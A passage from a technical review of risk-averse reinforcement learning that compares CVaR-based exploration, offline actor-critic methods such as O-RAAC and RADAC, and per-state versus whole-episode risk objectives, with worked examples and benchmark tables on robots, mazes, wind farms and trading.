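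The measures compared also differ in both shape and strength. Wang's measure at λ = 0.75 puts less weight on the worst tenth of outcomes than even CVaR at 0.25 does (0.30 against 0.40), so part of its advantage may come from being milder. Setting λ to about 1.03 would make the two weights equal and so test this explanation.

The level can also change during training. Greenberg and colleagues start at β = 1, where the objective is the ordinary mean, and lower β linearly to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. Early on, the agent learns from nearly all its episodes, including the successful ones.

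In the maze, this schedule alone wasn't enough. The agent learned the short path, which has the better mean, and kept taking it as β fell. Starting from a fully trained risk-neutral policy led to the same path. Greenberg and colleagues solved the problem by also making guards more common and increasing their penalties in training, using a sampler that searches for the conditions behind the worst returns. With both the schedule and the sampler, the agent found the safe path. With the sampler alone, it still failed to learn from its successes. The method needs a simulator or another way to control the training conditions, and it was developed for agents that learn from whole episodes. On a target like Risky Ant's, the schedule alone might work better than in the maze, because the ant's main difficulty seems to be learning to move anywhere.

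### Optimism while collecting data

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy et al., 2025) addresses exploration by modifying WCSAC, which maximises the mean reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost below a limit. The modified method, ORAC, uses one policy to collect data and another as the final policy.

At each step, ORAC takes the action that the cautious policy would choose on average and shifts it in a more promising direction. It finds that direction from the disagreement among several critics:

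1. For the reward, it takes the average of two critics and adds a multiple of their disagreement.
2. For each quantile of the cost, it takes the average over a set of critics and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement, then computes CVaR from these lowered quantiles.
3. It subtracts the cost from the reward, with a weight that grows when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and shrinks when it is below.
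4. It shifts the action along the gradient of the result, within a fixed distance of the cautious policy.

DSAC treats disagreement between critics as a reason for pessimism, while ORAC treats it as a reason for optimism, but only when collecting data. The cautious policy still learns by the usual rules, and the shift allowed during data collection declines to zero by the end of training.

McCarthy and colleagues used a version of the guarded maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always has a cost of 4. With a guard in 15 per cent of episodes, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit, but its CVaR at 0.05 is 20. They trained ten agents of each kind.

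| Chance of a guard | WCSAC: found the safe path | ORAC: found the safe path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The WCSAC agents that failed took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think these agents overestimated the cost of the long path and so never tried it properly. ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The maze needed a small bonus reward in one corner to draw agents towards the long path.

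The gains were smaller on two navigation tasks with obstacles, where the differences in reward were mostly within the variation between runs. The clearest improvement was on the harder task at CVaR 0.5, where ORAC's tail cost was 9.6, under the limit of 10, and WCSAC's was 11.9. At CVaR 0.25 on the same task, both methods exceeded the limit.

In a simulated building that had to stay comfortable through random power cuts, a risk-neutral agent scored −606 but broke the cost limit. WCSAC and ORAC both met the limit, scoring −1,418 and −1,299. ORAC's better exploration thus recovered about 15 per cent of the reward that WCSAC lost relative to the risk-neutral agent. The rest of the loss may be unavoidable for an agent that meets the limit.

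ORAC only partly addresses the Risky Ant result. Its objective applies CVaR to the cost and always counts reward in full, so successful episodes always influence the actor. An agent that maximises the CVaR of its return might collect the same optimistic data and still learn little from its successes. The offline experiment on Risky Ant suggests that good data can be enough, but none of these studies tested optimistic exploration on that task.

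### Fine-tuning a wind-farm controller

Bruninx and colleagues avoided the exploration problem with their wind-farm controller by training a risk-neutral agent first. They trained a distributional soft actor-critic on the mean return for 200,000 episodes, then fine-tuned copies for 50,000 more on CVaR at 0.05 and at 0.01. Both levels are more extreme than the one that failed on the ant, but none of the copies collapsed. The task is also much simpler, since the agent chooses one number each minute and an episode lasts only 15 minutes.

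The farm sells its expected output a day ahead. Every 15 minutes, it settles the difference between expected and actual output at a price that is unknown until the period ends. Cutting output is profitable when a surplus on the grid has made that price negative, but cutting too much makes the price positive again.

The agents were trained on data from the start of 2022 to mid-2023 and tested on the following six months. The table gives the average cost per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour, where negative numbers are income.

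| Controller, adjusting every minute | Average cost |
|---|---|
| None | €3.22 |
| Fixed price thresholds, common in industry | €1.47 |
| SAC | −€0.02 |
| Distributional agent, risk-neutral | −€0.12 |
| Distributional agent, two CVaR versions | −€0.07 and −€0.09 |

For the whole 370-megawatt farm, the risk-neutral agent turned a cost of about €1,190 per 15 minutes into an income of about €44. Nearly all of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and frequent adjustment, since ordinary SAC did almost as well. When the controllers could adjust output only every 15 minutes, the two kinds of agent were nearly equal, at €1.78 and €1.81. Caution cost at most €0.05 per megawatt, or about €18 for the farm, which is within the variation between runs.

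The cautious agents mainly spent less time cutting output, which reduced overshoots. At level 0.05, time spent cutting output fell by 11 per cent and overshoots fell by 16 per cent. At level 0.01, the reductions were 15 and 27 per cent. Agents that had overshot most before fine-tuning improved by up to half, while the others barely changed.

Bruninx and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall CVaR of costs between the cautious agents, which were trained on CVaR, and the risk-neutral one. Much of the tail of costs comes from periods when the wind is weaker than forecast and the grid is short of power. A farm can't produce more than the wind allows, so no controller can reduce those losses. When the researchers separated the periods by cause, they found that the cautious agents did slightly better where the farm's own cuts in output had created the risk.

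The number of quantiles may have limited the most cautious version. The critic had 32, and if they were evenly spaced, the lowest one represented the worst 3 per cent of outcomes. CVaR at 0.01 would then be the same as CVaR at 0.03, because the critic could not distinguish between losses within that 3 per cent.

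## Offline risk-averse actor-critic on recorded robot data

Even with a cautious objective, an agent that learns by trial and error has to fail many times before it knows what to avoid. Offline reinforcement learning removes those trials by training the agent only on a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) presented the first method for training a risk-averse policy this way, the offline risk-averse actor-critic (O-RAAC).

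### A correction to a recorded action

The critic's training target includes the value of the action that the policy would take in the next state. If the recordings contain no such action, the critic has to extrapolate. Some of its estimates will be too high, the actor will learn to prefer the overestimated actions, and no new trials will correct the errors.

O-RAAC limits this error by keeping the policy's actions close to recorded ones. It has three parts:

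1. The critic is an implicit quantile network, trained with 32 random quantiles each for the current and next returns.
2. A variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, learns which actions are typical in each state. Its encoder turns a recorded action into the mean and variance of a short random code, and its decoder rebuilds the action from the code and the state. The loss adds the squared rebuilding error to a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Once trained, the decoder can turn a random normal code into a plausible action b.
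3. The actor adds a small correction ξ to that action:

a = b + λ ξ(s, b).

For each motor, the correction and the command both range from −1 to 1. Most experiments used λ = 0.25, so the actor could shift a command by at most 0.25. Training adjusts ξ to raise CVaR at 0.1, estimated from eight quantiles. The autoencoder only imitates the recordings, so it copies reckless behavior as closely as careful behavior.

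### A car with a speed limit

Armengol Urpí and colleagues first tested the critic and actor without the autoencoder, on a simulated car that learned by trial and error. The car lost 10 points of reward at each step and gained 370 for reaching the goal. Each step above the speed limit also had a 0.2 probability of losing it another 25. Their agent stayed below the limit, and its mean return and CVaR at 0.1 were both 48. A risk-neutral agent and the Gaussian agent of Tang and colleagues both accelerated as hard as possible, with a mean return of 80 and a CVaR of about 16.

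Armengol Urpí and colleagues blame the Gaussian assumption for the second failure, but it doesn't seem to be the cause. At full acceleration, the penalties give the return a standard deviation of about 35. With a mean of 80, a normal distribution would then have a CVaR at 0.1 of just under 20, so an accurate Gaussian critic would have kept the car below the limit. The misprinted formula from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* would instead give about 54, making speeding look better than staying below the limit, at 48. Either the code contained that error or the critic badly underestimated the variance.

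### Penalties for speed and tilt

The main experiments used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Its "medium" data come from a partly trained agent and its "expert" data from a fully trained one. The physics are deterministic, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties to the rewards, each applied with probability 0.1 on any step that met its condition. The penalty was 70 for HalfCheetah when it ran faster than 4 (medium data) or 10 (expert data), 30 for Walker2d when its body tilted by more than 0.5 radians, and 50 for Hopper when its body tilted by more than 0.1 radians. Walker2d and Hopper episodes ended at twice those angles.

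The table compares O-RAAC with three other offline agents. O-D4PG has the same critic and autoencoder but maximises mean return. BEAR is also risk-neutral and stays near the data by a different method. O-WCPG is the Gaussian agent with an autoencoder added. Each cell gives CVaR at 0.1, mean return and average episode length. HalfCheetah episodes always last 200 steps, and episodes in the other environments last at most 500.

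| Data | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | BEAR | O-WCPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 / 331 / 200 | 66 / 341 / 200 | 15 / 312 / 200 | 76 / 316 / 200 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 / 1,180 / 200 | 556 / 1,010 / 200 | 44 / 557 / 200 | 248 / 905 / 200 |
| Walker2d, medium | 751 / 1,282 / 397 | 31 / 308 / 249 | 517 / 1,318 / 468 | −15 / 283 / 185 |
| Walker2d, expert | 1,172 / 2,006 / 432 | 773 / 1,870 / 405 | 1,017 / 1,783 / 463 | 362 / 1,372 / 301 |
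| Hopper, medium | 1,416 / 1,482 / 499 | 1,008 / 1,098 / 359 | 1,252 / 1,575 / 481 | −87 / 69 / 100 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 1,385 / 494 | 606 / 783 / 268 | 852 / 1,180 / 431 | 720 / 898 / 301 |

O-RAAC had the best CVaR on all six data sets, although its lead over O-D4PG on the expert HalfCheetah data was much smaller than the variation between runs. BEAR had longer episodes on Walker2d, although Armengol Urpí and colleagues write that O-RAAC had the longest. They picked the training snapshot with the best CVaR by running each candidate in the simulator, which someone with only recordings could not do.

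The penalties are also more frequent than they seem. A HalfCheetah that stays above the speed limit for a whole episode receives 20 of them on average, which works out to a penalty of 7 per step. Its ordinary reward is roughly its speed, so running at 5 instead of 4 gains about 1 per step and loses 7. A perfectly trained risk-neutral agent would therefore slow down too. The gap between O-RAAC and O-D4PG on this robot reflects how well each one learned, not different preferences about risk.

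### Shifts inside and outside the guarantee

CVaR comes with a robustness guarantee, because it equals the mean return under the worst allowed reweighting of the outcomes. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, write out which reweightings count:

CVaR at level β = min E[wZ], over all weights w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/β and E[w] = 1.

At β = 0.1, no outcome may become more than ten times as likely as before. For the brisk walk at β = 0.25, the chance of a fall may rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The mean return is then 12 − 32 × 0.4 = −0.8, which is the CVaR found earlier. The guarantee covers any change in the world that only reweights, within this limit, the returns the policy could already get.

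The CVaR guarantee doesn't cover new outcomes. If a heavier robot breaks when it falls and the return is −40 instead of −20, the old CVaR is no longer a lower bound. Small changes at each step can also add up to more than the guarantee allows. For the HalfCheetah that always runs above the speed limit, the worst tenth of episodes contain about 28 penalties, which reduce the return by about 1,900. If the chance of a penalty doubles to 0.2 per step, the average reduction rises to 2,800. A rise from 0.10 to 0.14 is enough to use up the protection. The guarantee also applies only to the policy's true return distribution, so it doesn't cover errors in the critic's estimate.

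Armengol Urpí and colleagues test distribution shift narrowly, as the gap between the situations in the recordings and those the trained policy gets into, and their evidence is the mean returns in the table above. O-RAAC had the highest mean of the four agents on all three expert data sets (1,180, 2,006 and 1,385, against 1,010, 1,870 and 1,180 for the best competitor). On each medium data set, its mean was slightly below the best agent's. The researchers suggest that pessimism helps most where the recordings lack variety. On the expert Hopper data, for instance, O-D4PG leaned away from the penalised tilt but went too far to the other side, where it had few recordings to learn from.

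Mass, friction, motors and penalties stayed the same between training and testing. The results support using pessimism to compensate for sparse data, but they do not show how the policies would perform on a different robot.

### Caution from the data and caution from the risk measure

O-RAAC limits risk in two ways. Its risk measure steers it away from actions that sometimes turn out badly, and its autoencoder keeps it away from actions that are missing from the recorded data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues removed each component in turn.

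The risk measure was close to useless without the autoencoder, with CVaR at 0.1 between −55 and 71 on five data sets and 474 on the sixth. The autoencoder alone, which copies the recordings, did better on five of the six but worse than the full agent on all six. O-D4PG keeps the autoencoder and replaces CVaR with the mean, so comparing it with the full agent isolates the effect of the risk measure. Compared with O-D4PG, CVaR training raised CVaR at 0.1 by 39 to 720.

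Caution doesn't explain all of that gain. O-D4PG was trained to maximize the mean return, yet its mean was lower than O-RAAC's on five data sets. On the medium Walker2d data, its mean was 308, below the 425 of plain imitation. As with the Atari and Risky Ant results, the risk-averse objective seems to have made learning easier.

The two sources can also conflict. Most of the expert HalfCheetah recordings are above the speed limit, so staying close to them keeps the robot at dangerous speeds. When Armengol Urpí and colleagues varied λ, values near 0 produced a policy that copied the recordings and had poor returns in the tail of the distribution, while values near 1 made the policy more vulnerable to the critic's errors. The best settings were between 0.05 and 0.5, depending on the robot.

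A similar conflict appears in Risky Ant, where a risk-neutral agent made the recordings. In *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a CVaR at 0.1 of −1,247 for O-RAAC. The method of Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, which doesn't tie the actor to recorded actions, had reached −687. Chen and colleagues think imitating risk-neutral data hurt O-RAAC's performance.

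A single risk measure can also make a policy cautious about both missing data and randomness. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, learned several models of the physics from the recordings and trained the policy on pessimistic samples of the next state, drawn from all the models. When the recordings lack data on an action, the models' predictions differ and the samples spread out, so the policy avoids that action just as it avoids actions with random outcomes.

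Their ablations show that the balance between caution about chance and caution about missing data depends on the task. In simulated currency trading, where prices are random, CVaR at 0.1 was 64 for the full method, 61 with a single model and 31 without risk aversion. Nearly all of the improvement came from caution about chance, which also lowered the mean from 100 to 79. On standard robot tasks, where the physics involve no chance, risk aversion protected against missing data, and removing it made training diverge or perform worse on many data sets.

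### Later results on the same robots

O-RAAC did not keep its lead over risk-neutral agents in later tests by Rigter and colleagues. They recorded data from Hopper and Walker2d while random forces pushed the robots, then tested the trained agents under the same kind of pushes. On a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score, O-RAAC's CVaR at 0.1 was between 1 and 19 on the 12 data sets. The risk-neutral methods CQL and TD3+BC both scored higher on every data set.

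*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) also used the penalised robots and the medium data. It gave two risk-neutral offline methods, TD3+BC and AWAC, a distributional critic and a risk-averse objective. The objective puts weight 0.8 on CVaR at 0.2, measured over the whole episode, and weight 0.2 on the mean. The table shows CVaR at 0.2 on a similar scale.

| Robot | O-RAAC | TD3+BC | TD3+BC, risk-averse | AWAC | AWAC, risk-averse |
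|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 19 | 43 | 39 | 37 | 48 |
| Hopper | 27 | 57 | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 70 | 82 | 28 | 43 |

The choice of offline method mattered more than the choice of risk measure. Risk aversion improved tail returns on Walker2d and worsened them on Hopper, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles.

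To model the recorded actions better, Chen and colleagues replaced O-RAAC's autoencoder with a diffusion model, which builds an action by removing noise step by step and can represent more varied behaviour. They kept O-RAAC's correction. They report a better CVaR than O-RAAC's on all six of the original data sets. But Fukazawa and colleagues tested a version of this design on six data sets that mix recordings of good and poor policies, and it did worse than O-RAAC on four of them.

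Fukazawa and colleagues argue that the correction itself is at fault. If the recordings contain two separate clusters of actions, a small shift from either can land in the gap between them. They counted how often each policy's action was unusually far from the nearest one recorded in a similar state. This happened for 29 per cent of O-RAAC's actions on HalfCheetah, 12 per cent on Hopper and 6 per cent on Walker2d. Their own agent, RADAC, has no correction and stayed at about 1 per cent. Its actor is a diffusion model trained with a single loss both to reproduce recorded actions and to raise CVaR at 0.1.

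Removing either part of that loss gave the following results, averaged over three runs on recordings from agents that were still learning:

| Training loss | HalfCheetah: mean / CVaR at 0.1 | Walker2d: mean / CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and CVaR | 519 / 341 | 586 / 128 |
| Imitation only | 486 / 270 | 617 / −96 |
| CVaR only | 3 / −28 | −14 / −53 |

Imitation accounts for most of the score, as in 2021. On Walker2d, the CVaR term improves the lower tail of returns but slightly reduces the mean. The ablation doesn't include a version that maximises mean return with the same actor and critic, so it can't separate the effect of risk aversion from the effect of learning from rewards at all.

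In the main comparison, RADAC had the best CVaR on all six data sets. In a second comparison, with 1,000-step episodes and a fixed training snapshot for every method, at least one risk-neutral agent had a better CVaR than RADAC on four of the six. The choice of snapshot evidently affects the results about as much as the objective does.

The cleanest offline test of the risk measure comes from finance. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* trained agents to divide money between US shares, gold and cash on the first 80 per cent of daily prices from 2005 to 2024, then tested them on the rest. The agents used the same critic and imitation penalty, and differed only in how much weight they gave to CVaR at 0.2. With all the weight on the mean, the test-period mean return was 99 and CVaR was 1, on a scale where the expert's mean is 100. With 80 per cent of the weight on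 CVaR, the mean was 85 and CVaR was 31. Risk aversion learned from earlier prices therefore improved CVaR on later ones, but lowered the mean return by about a seventh. Putting all the weight on CVaR gave a similar average CVaR (33), but with a standard deviation of 41 between runs.

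## Caution at each step and caution over a whole episode

The portfolio agents measured risk over a whole episode, but most of the agents before them do not. The implicit quantile agents, the Gaussian driving agent, the DSAC of Ma and colleagues and O-RAAC all maximise per-state CVaR, which is the CVaR of the return still to come from the current state, as if the episode had just begun. Experiments usually report episode CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction β of complete episodes. The two measures can favour different actions, which is another possible reason why CVaR at 0.1 failed in Risky Ant.

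### Too cautious, and not cautious enough

Suppose β = 0.5 and an episode has a 1/2 chance of ending at once with a return of 10. Otherwise the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 6 or −2 with equal probability. Per-state CVaR depends only on the returns from this choice. The worst half of the gamble is −2, so the agent takes the certain 0.

Measured from the start, the worst half of all episodes are the ones in which the agent has to choose. Their average return is 0 if the agent always takes the certain 0, and 2 if it always gambles. Episode CVaR therefore favours the gamble, and the per-state rule is too cautious.

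The agent can make the opposite error when it has been lucky. Suppose half of all episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the rest, the agent chooses between a certain 2 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes is an equal mix of −2 and 10, which averages 4, so the per-state agent gambles. But over whole episodes, the worst half is one quarter −2 and three quarters 0, which averages −0.5, whereas it would average 0 if the agent took the certain 2.

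| Situation at the choice | Per-state CVaR: certain / gamble | Episode CVaR: certain / gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky so far | 0 / −2 | 0 / 2 |
| Lucky so far | 2 / 4 | 0 / −0.5 |

### A third objective

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, asked what the per-state rule actually optimises. One candidate was episode CVaR, which they call static. The other was dynamic, or nested, CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at every step:

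D(s,a) = CVaR of [r + γ D(s′,a′)].

The nested measure applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR of the steps that follow. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that this compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. For example, if an episode is ten fair coin flips that each give a reward of 1 or −1, the CVaR of the total reward at 0.5 is about −2.5. The nested CVaR is −10, a total that occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes.

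Lim and Malik proved by counterexample that the per-state rule can miss the best policy under both measures. Their examples use general probabilities, but coin flips and β = 0.4 are enough. Suppose an agent can take a certain 0.05 or play a game that pays 0 if two flips both come up tails and 1 otherwise. The game's CVaR is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.4 = 0.375, so the per-state agent plays. Under the nested measure, if the first flip is tails, the second is worth 0 because tails fills its worst 40 per cent of outcomes. The first flip is then worth 0 for the same reason, so the certain 0.05 is better under this measure.

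In the other example, the agent chooses only after the first flip has come up tails. The second flip now has a CVaR of 0, so the per-state agent takes the 0.05. Its episodes return 1 or 0.05, and their CVaR is 0.05. Flipping again would have given an episode CVaR of 0.375.

In both examples the best policy depends only on the current state, so a lack of memory does not explain why the per-state agent fails. A more accurate critic would not help it either.

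### Tracking a threshold

The remedy starts from another way to write CVaR:

CVaR at level β = max over s of { s − E[max(s − Z, 0)]/β }.

The best s is the β-quantile of the return Z. With s fixed at that value, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall below s. In the first gamble example, s is 6 for an agent that gambles. The certain 0 always falls short by 6, while the gamble falls short by 8 half the time, or 4 on average, so the agent gambles. In the second example, s is 0. The certain 2 never falls short and the gamble sometimes does, so the agent takes the certain 2.

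After each reward r, the agent updates its threshold s to (s − r)/γ, the return it still needs to reach the original target. After bad luck, the threshold may be above every possible outcome, so the agent maximises the mean. After good luck, only the worst outcomes fall below it, so the agent guards only against those. If the agent is so far ahead that no outcome can fall below the threshold, it has no reason to prefer any action. This explains two descriptions that seem to conflict. Lim and Malik write that an agent can take more risks once it has collected enough reward, while *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* describes it as becoming more cautious after favourable events.

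Lim and Malik add this threshold to an ordinary quantile agent. Each recorded step includes the threshold at that moment. To build a training target, the program updates the threshold and uses the critic's quantiles to pick the next action with the smallest average shortfall. The critic does not take the threshold as an input, so the agent needs less data because it does not have to experience the same step under many thresholds.

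That shortcut is valid only if the best policy depends on the state alone, as *Beyond CVaR* (2025) also notes. In general, the best action for episode CVaR depends on the rewards collected so far. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) observes that most CVaR methods consider only policies that ignore these rewards.

Even where the restriction holds, Lim and Malik proved only that the best policy's return distribution is a fixed point of their update, under some further conditions. They left open whether training reaches it, and the gamble example shows how it might not. If the unlucky branch has probability 0.6, the gamble still has the higher episode CVaR, 1.2 against 0. But if the agent currently takes the certain 0, the 0.5-quantile of its returns is 0. With a threshold of 0, the certain 0 has no shortfall and the gamble does, so the agent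 keeps taking the certain 0 and the threshold stays at 0. Starting with a high threshold avoids this, because the agent begins by maximising the mean.

In a test with a known answer, the agent made three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Independent noise partly cancels over three steps, so the riskier option is best over the episode for β above about 0.63. At the last choice, the per-state agent accounts for only one step, so it chooses the safer option whenever β is below about 0.83. The threshold agent had a better CVaR than the per-state agent at every level tested.

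The threshold agent also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options. Lim and Malik trained the agents on simulated prices fitted to ten large US companies from 2005 to 2015, then tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The advantage was largest at small β. On the Atari game Asterix, with CVaR at 0.25, the threshold agent's returns were more concentrated and had a better CVaR overall. The per-state agent did worse than the risk-neutral one in both mean and CVaR. Dabney and colleagues had found in 2018 that per-state caution helped on this game, but they used a different measure. Lim and Malik measured discounted returns, which depend mostly on the start of the game, and had only three training runs.

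### Conditioning on the history

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a more extreme example. An agent chooses twice between a certain −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the per-state agent takes −5 both times and always ends with −10. Gambling twice has an episode CVaR of 79, because both gambles fail only once in a hundred episodes. (The 7.9 in their main text leaves out the division by 0.1.)

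Trajectory Q-Learning gives the critic the history of states and actions and trains it to predict the return of the whole episode, including rewards already received. The actor can then maximise any distortion risk measure of that prediction. A second, ordinary critic supplies the part of the training target that covers future rewards.

The theory behind Trajectory Q-Learning assumes that actions have predictable effects on the state. Adding a known amount to every outcome raises CVaR by the same amount, so it can't change which action is better. A history that revealed the agent's past rewards would therefore lead to the same choices as the per-state rule. Trajectory Q-Learning avoids this because all the luck is assumed to be in the rewards, and its history leaves them out, so past luck stays uncertain. In the gamble example with the early 10, reaching the choice reveals that the 10 did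 not come, so this agent would take the certain 0 too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is limited to deterministic dynamics.

Their first experiment fits the assumption. On a small grid, each step gives a reward of −2, blue cells always give 20, and yellow cells give 100 with probability 0.75. At β = 0.1, one yellow cell is worth 0 on its own, but three together are worth 84, while three blue cells are worth 60. The per-state agent settled on blue cells, Lim and Malik's agent did slightly better, and Trajectory Q-Learning found the best route.

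The second was a continuous task in which a car had to rock its way out of a valley. At each step, pushing with force a (between −1 and 1) brought a penalty of c(2 − |a|) with probability 1/(4 − 3|a|). The penalty was c every time at full force, and nearly 2c about one time in four at almost no force. With c at 0.5 or more, the history-based agent did much better than a per-state agent built on TD3, which could hardly complete the task. With c at 0.25 or less, the gap was small. The history-based agent's networks also took the last ten steps as input, so the objective may not explain the whole gap.

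Zhou and colleagues proved that each policy improvement leaves the policy's risk measure at least as good as before, but they did not prove that repeated updates converge from an arbitrary starting critic.

### Learning only from failures

A policy gradient on whole episodes targets episode CVaR directly. The agent runs N episodes, finds the β-quantile q of their returns, and updates the policy by

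(1/βN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where the first sum covers only episodes with a return Rᵢ of at most q. Every weight Rᵢ − q is zero or negative. The agent therefore makes the actions in its worst episodes less likely, but it never directly reinforces a success.

This is the "blindness to success" that Greenberg and colleagues described. It is separate from the mismatch between per-state and episode CVaR, because an agent with the right objective can still learn nothing. In their guarded maze, as many as 90 per cent of a standard agent's episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and returned −32, so all the weights were zero.

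They addressed this with the gradual schedule for β and the sampler of dangerous conditions that together solved the maze. The program gives less weight to episodes from conditions that the sampler draws more often, so that the objective stays the same. One fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions, in case the dangers change as the agent learns.

The combined method also worked outside the maze. In a driving game, a car had to follow a leader that braked hard in 0.2 per cent of its decisions. At β = 0.01, the combined method reduced the average cost of the worst episodes by 28 per cent, while the standard CVaR agent did worse on this measure than a risk-neutral one. In another task, agents assigned servers to user requests, which peaked suddenly about once in 72 episodes. The risk-neutral agent normally ran four servers, the standard CVaR agent eight and the combined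 method five. The combined method's worst-case costs were 44 per cent below the risk-neutral agent's and 17 per cent below the standard CVaR agent's, while its average cost was only 7 per cent above the risk-neutral agent's. Much of the standard agent's caution was evidently unnecessary, even for reducing the worst-case costs it was trained to reduce.

The sampler needs control over the training conditions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, removed that requirement. They assume that an agent needs to be cautious only in some states, and write its policy as

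π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s).

The program trains the risk-neutral policy πⁿ on every recorded episode to maximise the mean return. The CVaR gradient trains only π′ and the weight w. In a maze where the short path crosses a cell with a very noisy reward, w was high only near the start, where the agent has to turn towards the longer path. From there on, πⁿ was good enough.

In the robot tests, HalfCheetah and Ant earned equal rewards for moving forwards or backwards, but beyond a certain point in one direction the reward became noisy, though its mean stayed the same. A risk-averse robot should go the other way. At β = 0.2, the mixture agent did so on both robots, while robots trained with the standard CVaR gradient stayed near where they started.

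Luo and colleagues also built continuous-action versions of the per-state rule and of Lim and Malik's threshold rule, but neither worked well in general. Luo and colleagues blame the objectives, but the updates in their paper multiply the critic's risk value by the gradient of the action's log-probability instead of following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Such updates are often noisy, so these results are weak evidence about the quantile actors described earlier. With mixtures, starting from a fully trained risk-neutral policy often produced a poor risk-averse one, except in the maze, where the best risk-neutral actions were easy to calculate.

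### Actor-critics for the whole episode

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) combines a quantile critic with an episode-level objective for continuous actions. A spectral risk measure is a distortion risk measure that never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one. Examples include CVaR, Wang's measure with positive λ, and mixtures of CVaR with the mean.

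The method extends the threshold idea. Any such measure with bounded weights equals the highest value, over a set of concave functions h, of the average of h(return) plus a term that depends only on h. For CVaR, h rises with slope 1/β up to the threshold and is flat beyond it. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program calculates h from the critic's estimate of the return distribution at the start of the episode.
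2. It trains the actor to maximise the average of h over the whole episode's return. The actor and critic both receive two extra inputs, the discounted reward collected so far and the current discount γᵗ.

In the version built on TD3, the actor still follows the slopes of the critic's quantiles, but it counts a slope only if that quantile's remaining return, added to the reward already collected, would rank among the worst fraction β of episodes. Moghimi and Ku proved that the alternation never lowers the objective, but it can still stall, as in the gamble with the 0.6 branch.

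They tested the method on O-RAAC's robots with random penalties, using the same mix of CVaR and mean as in their offline tests. Here, though, the agents learned by trial and error. Each cell gives the mean and CVaR at 0.2, averaged over five runs, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3, episode risk | DSAC | DSAC, per-state risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 82 / 76 | 98 / 93 | 81 / 68 | 79 / 70 |
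| Hopper | 100 / 95 | 101 / 99 | 62 / 53 | 54 / 47 |
| Walker2d | 82 / 67 | 97 / 94 | 76 / 31 | 80 / 27 |

Applying a risk measure to the whole episode raised TD3's CVaR by 17, 4 and 27 points, while applying one at each state changed DSAC's by 2, −6 and −4. Comparing the two risk-averse agents directly would exaggerate the benefit of episode-level risk, because TD3 was already ahead of DSAC without risk aversion. Moghimi and Ku also warn that a risk measure applied to a soft critic can include the entropy bonus, which Ma and colleagues had kept separate.

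A second version, whose actor chooses actions partly at random, improved less consistently. Episode risk raised its CVaR from 40 to 89 on HalfCheetah, left it at 85 on Walker2d and lowered it from 105 to 97 on Hopper. In a simulated HIV treatment, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days, TD3 with episode risk had a mean of 100 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 54, while DSAC with per-state risk had a mean of 88 and a CVaR of 31.

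Moghimi and Ku provide the cleanest comparison. In a simulated trading task, they used TD3 with the same family of risk measure and changed only whether it applied to the whole episode or to each state. The per-state version was more conservative and had lower average returns. This agrees with the first gamble example, though one trading task can't show how often the per-state rule errs toward caution.

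### The case for the per-state rule

The per-state rule is much simpler because the agent needs no threshold, no record of past rewards and no estimate of the return distribution at the start, which can be wrong. When early luck varies little between episodes, the running threshold stays close to the β-quantile of the remaining return, and the two rules choose nearly the same actions.

Per-state caution is also consistent as an episode unfolds. An agent that maximises episode CVaR may plan a gamble it would reject if it evaluated the situation afresh on arrival. In the first example, it accepts a one-in-two chance of −2 because it could have received 10 but did not. A per-state agent applies the same rule in every state, so its critic's estimates can rely on later choices following that rule too. However, the formal guarantee of consistency applies to the nested measure. *On the Approximation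 and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) describes nested measures as time-consistent, with their own Bellman equations, and episode measures as easier to interpret.

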